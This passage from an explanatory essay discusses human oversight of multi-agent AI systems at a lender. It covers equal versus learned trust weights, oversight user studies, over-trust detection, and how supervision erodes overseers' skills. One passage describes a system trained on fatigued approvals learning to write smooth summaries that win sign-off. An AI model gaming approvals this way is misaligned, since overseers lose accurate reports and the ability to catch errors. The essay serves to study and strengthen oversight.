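An operator who distrusts the learned weights can make them all equal, which requires no opinion about any particular agent. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of forecasting research, reports that a plain average, which gives every forecast equal weight, often outperforms more complicated weighting schemes. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a comparison in which the best schemes were often those that adapted to the data little or not at all. Economists call the success of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle, because the ideal weights can never do worse than equal ones.

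The main explanation is that learned weights are only estimates of the ideal ones. Suppose two agents each estimate the same quantity without bias. Let w* be the ideal weight on the first agent, with the rest on the second. Using some other weight w adds

D(w − w*)²

to the average squared error, where D is the average squared gap between the two agents' estimates. With equal weights, w is 0.5 and the penalty is fixed. With a learned weight, the penalty depends on how far the estimate of w* tends to be off. Learning therefore pays only if its typical error is smaller than the distance between w* and 0.5.

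When the agents are about equally good, ideal weights are only slightly more accurate than equal weights. Suppose two agents make independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. The ideal weight on the better agent is 0.59, which gives an average squared error of 0.590, while equal weights give 0.610, only 3% more. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the agents don't change, weights learned from ten past cases give 0.664 on average, and weights learned from 100 cases give 0.596. Learned weights match equal weights at about 32 cases. Ten agents with the same 3% to gain would need about 280 cases, because the system has to estimate nine weights instead of one.

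*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that estimated weights can vary so much that they are often further from the ideal than equal weights. *Forecast combinations* adds that the ideal weights often improve on equal weights by too little to make up for errors in estimating them.

Equal weights are a poor choice when the agents clearly differ in accuracy. If the lender's agents are right 84%, 66% and 60% of the time and err independently, switching from the learned weights to equal ones would lower accuracy from 84% to 79%. Equal weights also give too much power to copies of one model, so the operator should first divide the weight equally among the models and then divide each model's share among its copies.

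Resetting to equal weights makes the most sense when an operator has reason to doubt the learned weights and has few outcomes to learn from. It is also harder to abuse than letting the operator choose any weights, because there is only one equal weighting.

Operators who prefer their own weights should have to show that those weights beat equal weights, and this can take a lot of data. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that when two combinations use the same models with different weights, variability in the models can easily obscure even large differences due to the weights. Suppose an operator tries new weights on 400 past loan applications with known outcomes, and the decision changes on 20 of them. If the new weights are right on 13 of those and the old weights on 7, accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. But if the two sets of weights were equally good, a split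 at least that uneven would still happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

### People working with AI agents

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people edited the plan that a team of agents would carry out. The system, AMBIPOM, draws the plan as a graph of subtasks, each assigned to an agent. A user can add or delete subtasks, change the links between them or reassign them to other agents, and the software makes exactly those changes. The user can also ask a language model, in ordinary language, to revise all or part of the plan.

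Reassigning a subtask is a little like moving all its weight from one agent to another. Thirteen frequent users of language models, all from one research laboratory, tried the full system and a simpler version. They mixed direct edits with written requests and had to trade off effort, control and risk. The study can show how people might use such controls, but its sample is too small to estimate reliably how much the controls improve results.

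Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Besides reviewing finished code, the developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and watched it work. Because agent-written code is hard to review, they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

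Operators of weighted systems will probably take shortcuts too. An obvious one is to assume the weights are fine as long as overall accuracy hasn't dropped, but the edit for patients over 100 shows how much operators could miss that way.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot designed to detect when a person trusts it too much. The chatbot scores how much the person seems to trust it and how trustworthy it seems to be, and it intervenes when the gap between the two scores passes a threshold. The researchers logged 144 steps in 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. In all six observed cases of too much trust, the chatbot's corrections narrowed the gap.

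Six successes out of six could occur even if the true success rate were little more than half. The method may also produce part of the result, because a human observer enters the evidence about the chatbot's trustworthiness. If the observer counts a correction as good evidence, the gap narrows even if the person's judgment hasn't changed. Unusually large gaps also tend to shrink on their own.

One weight in CRiDiT is easy to misread. The score for human trust combines what people do with what they report, and the designers set the weights at 0.7 and 0.3. The program then squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, so the weights it uses are 0.845 and 0.155. An operator who saw 0.7 on the screen would underestimate how much behaviour counts.

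A direct test of trust weights would be fairly simple to run. A lender could recruit loan officers and randomly assign them to see no weights, to see the weights, or to see and change them. It would then score their decisions on past applications that they hadn't seen, and compare them with the decisions that the original weights and equal weights would have produced. The main expense would be the officers. Each officer who can change the weights produces only one set, so 50 of them provide only 50 independent results, however many applications the lender uses.

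### Keeping the overseer's skill

Most of these studies lasted minutes or hours, but an operator may supervise a system for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires. Agents produce more than a person can read, and people stop paying attention after repeated requests for approval. Overseers also get worse at the underlying work because they do less of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which people become less prepared for a machine's failures as the machine gets better.

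Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage can spread to the agents. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system learns to write smooth summaries.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize while a long plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but reply that a tired or unskilled person can't make good use of an explanation. Their reply is sensible and fits the apartment experiments, where extra information made a large mistake harder to notice. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is less settled, because much of it concerns people who use AI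 to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise it.

An operator who sets three weights a month doesn't have to approve 10,000 loans, so fatigue should be less of a problem. But that operator may go for months without reading an application, and will then struggle to judge whether 0.6 is the right weight for the credit-history agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. At the lender, each operator could assess 20 applications a month before seeing the agents' outputs. That would maintain the operator's skill, and the third apartment experiment suggests that people who form their own view first are less easily misled by a model's numbers.

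Alerts can direct attention to unusual cases, as the red message did. But the researchers wrote that message by hand for two apartments they knew were odd, and an automatic alert makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of 10,000 applications contain something the agents can't handle, and an alert catches 90% of those but also goes off for 5% of the rest. It goes off 585 times, including 495 false alarms, so staff may learn to ignore it. Alerts about the weights are more manageable because there are only three weights. The system could warn the operator whenever one of them changes more in a week than it did in any week of the past year.

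The lender could also require a written reason for every change, as Fildes and Goodwin recommend for forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they studied did so effectively. They also warn that people can explain almost anything. On the day Saddam Hussein was captured in 2003, a news channel used the capture to explain a rise in the price of US government bonds and, half an hour later, a fall. To be useful, a reason must be one that could turn out to be wrong. For example, "the credit-history agent refuses self-employed applicants who later repay" is easier to check than "the credit-history agent is too strict", because a reviewer would know which loans to look at.

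Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agents' output to see whether overseers catch them. If an overseer misses too many, the employer can arrange a break, a change of task or more training. The lender could test oversight of the weights in the same way, by swapping two of them in a copy of the system that makes no real decisions and checking whether the operator notices.

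These tests have to be fairly large to estimate a detection rate precisely. An operator who catches 12 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their work to score well on it. Testers can also plant only the errors they have thought of. If nobody at the lender has realized that two agents overlook jobs that are about to end, nobody will plant that mistake, and an operator could pass every test without learning to look for it.
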